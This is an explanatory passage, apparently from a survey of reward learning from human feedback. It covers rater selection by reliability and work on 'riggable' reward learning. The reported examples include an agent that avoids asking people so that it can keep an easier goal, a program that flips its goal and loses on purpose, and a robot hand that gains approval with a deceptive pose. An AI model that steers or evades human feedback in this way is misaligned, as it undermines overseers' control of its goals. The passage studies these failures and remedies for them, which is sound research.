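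Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 raters, with β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants. Their algorithm picked the rater whose answer should most reduce the expected error in the reward. Over 100 questions, choosing raters this way worked better than always asking the most reliable rater, picking raters at random or always using one with β = 1. The algorithm began with reliable raters, to learn which features were good or bad, and moved to less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

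Freedman and colleagues' algorithm also chooses when to ask, weighing the cost of asking each rater against the value of acting on its current estimates. In simulations of the conference problem, it earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, and it estimated the student's values more accurately. It did much worse when it could choose only when to ask and the rater was picked at random.

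The comparison favors the new algorithm because the fixed methods always asked the middle one of three professors, whose β was 0.01. Even with a 7-point difference between two kinds of paper, this professor would pick the better one only 52% of the time. A rater's mistakes help measure the size of a difference only when they are neither very rare nor close to random, and it would take roughly 100,000 of this professor's answers to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 1.

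Both methods work well for random error that varies between people, but they assume that the raters share one reward, and they do not model systematic bias. Estimating reliability from how often raters agree could make the problem worse. If nine people watched the robot hand from the front and one from the side, the person who could see that the grasp was false would look like the least reliable rater. Where people want different things, choosing whom to ask also means choosing whose wishes the surrogate learns.

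### When the agent can steer the answers

So far, the policy has exploited answers that people would have given anyway. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that chooses its actions partly for their effect on what it will learn. Its value for a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h),

where h is a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process gives to the reward function R after that history. The policy appears to have one job, to bring about histories that score well. But it also influences which reward function does the scoring, and some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others.

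In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can get 10 by asking the mother. It does better by asking her even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, because 9 is still more than 1. The child therefore chooses an action that is worse under both goals to make sure it adopts the goal with the higher reward.

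Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to learn. An unriggable process can still be manipulated. For example, a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. This is unriggable because the program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it does best by reversing the goal and losing on purpose. A stronger condition, which they call uninfluenceable, requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter.

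One test of the idea used a small grid in which an agent could collect money, collect a stethoscope or first visit a parent. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", meaning that the agent should collect the stethoscope, the agent avoided them. Until it asked, it gave each goal a probability of one half, so going straight for the money had an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Visiting the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope would have brought only 0.7. The agent's actual reward was −0.1, judged by the goal that the parents would have named. Because the agent learned not to ask, it would have looked more efficient to anyone counting labels.

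This result depends on three conditions. The agent must be able to affect the answers or avoid them, it must be able to predict the effect, and its training must reward it according to whatever goal it ends up with. Most of the systems in the earlier sections do not meet the third condition. Their policies train against the current surrogate, and a separate algorithm chooses the questions, so the policy gains nothing directly from a future change in the surrogate. The robot hand found a pose that people approved of through ordinary trial and error, without needing a plan to change its reward.

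The conditions are easier to meet when one agent plans both its actions and its questions, as in Freedman and colleagues' method. The method treats the person's values as fixed and the answers as evidence about them, so the learning process is uninfluenceable as long as the agent's model of the raters is right. If a rater could be talked into an answer and the model did not account for this, the agent could again change what it learned by influencing the rater's answers.

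Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent pursues the goal that people would have named if it had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. An agent trained this way could predict that she would say "doctor", so it went straight to the stethoscope and got 0.9. It had nothing to gain from manipulating her answer, because its goal depended on what she would have said under the default.

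Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has a serious drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the freedom to correct the surrogate during training conflicts with the guarantee. Developers would have to settle much of the process in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking. The experiments cover only a twelve-square grid in which the agent could learn exactly how each parent would answer. Outside such a grid, the agent needs a model of which answers to trust. For the robot hand, that model would have had to discount the judgements of people who could not see depth.
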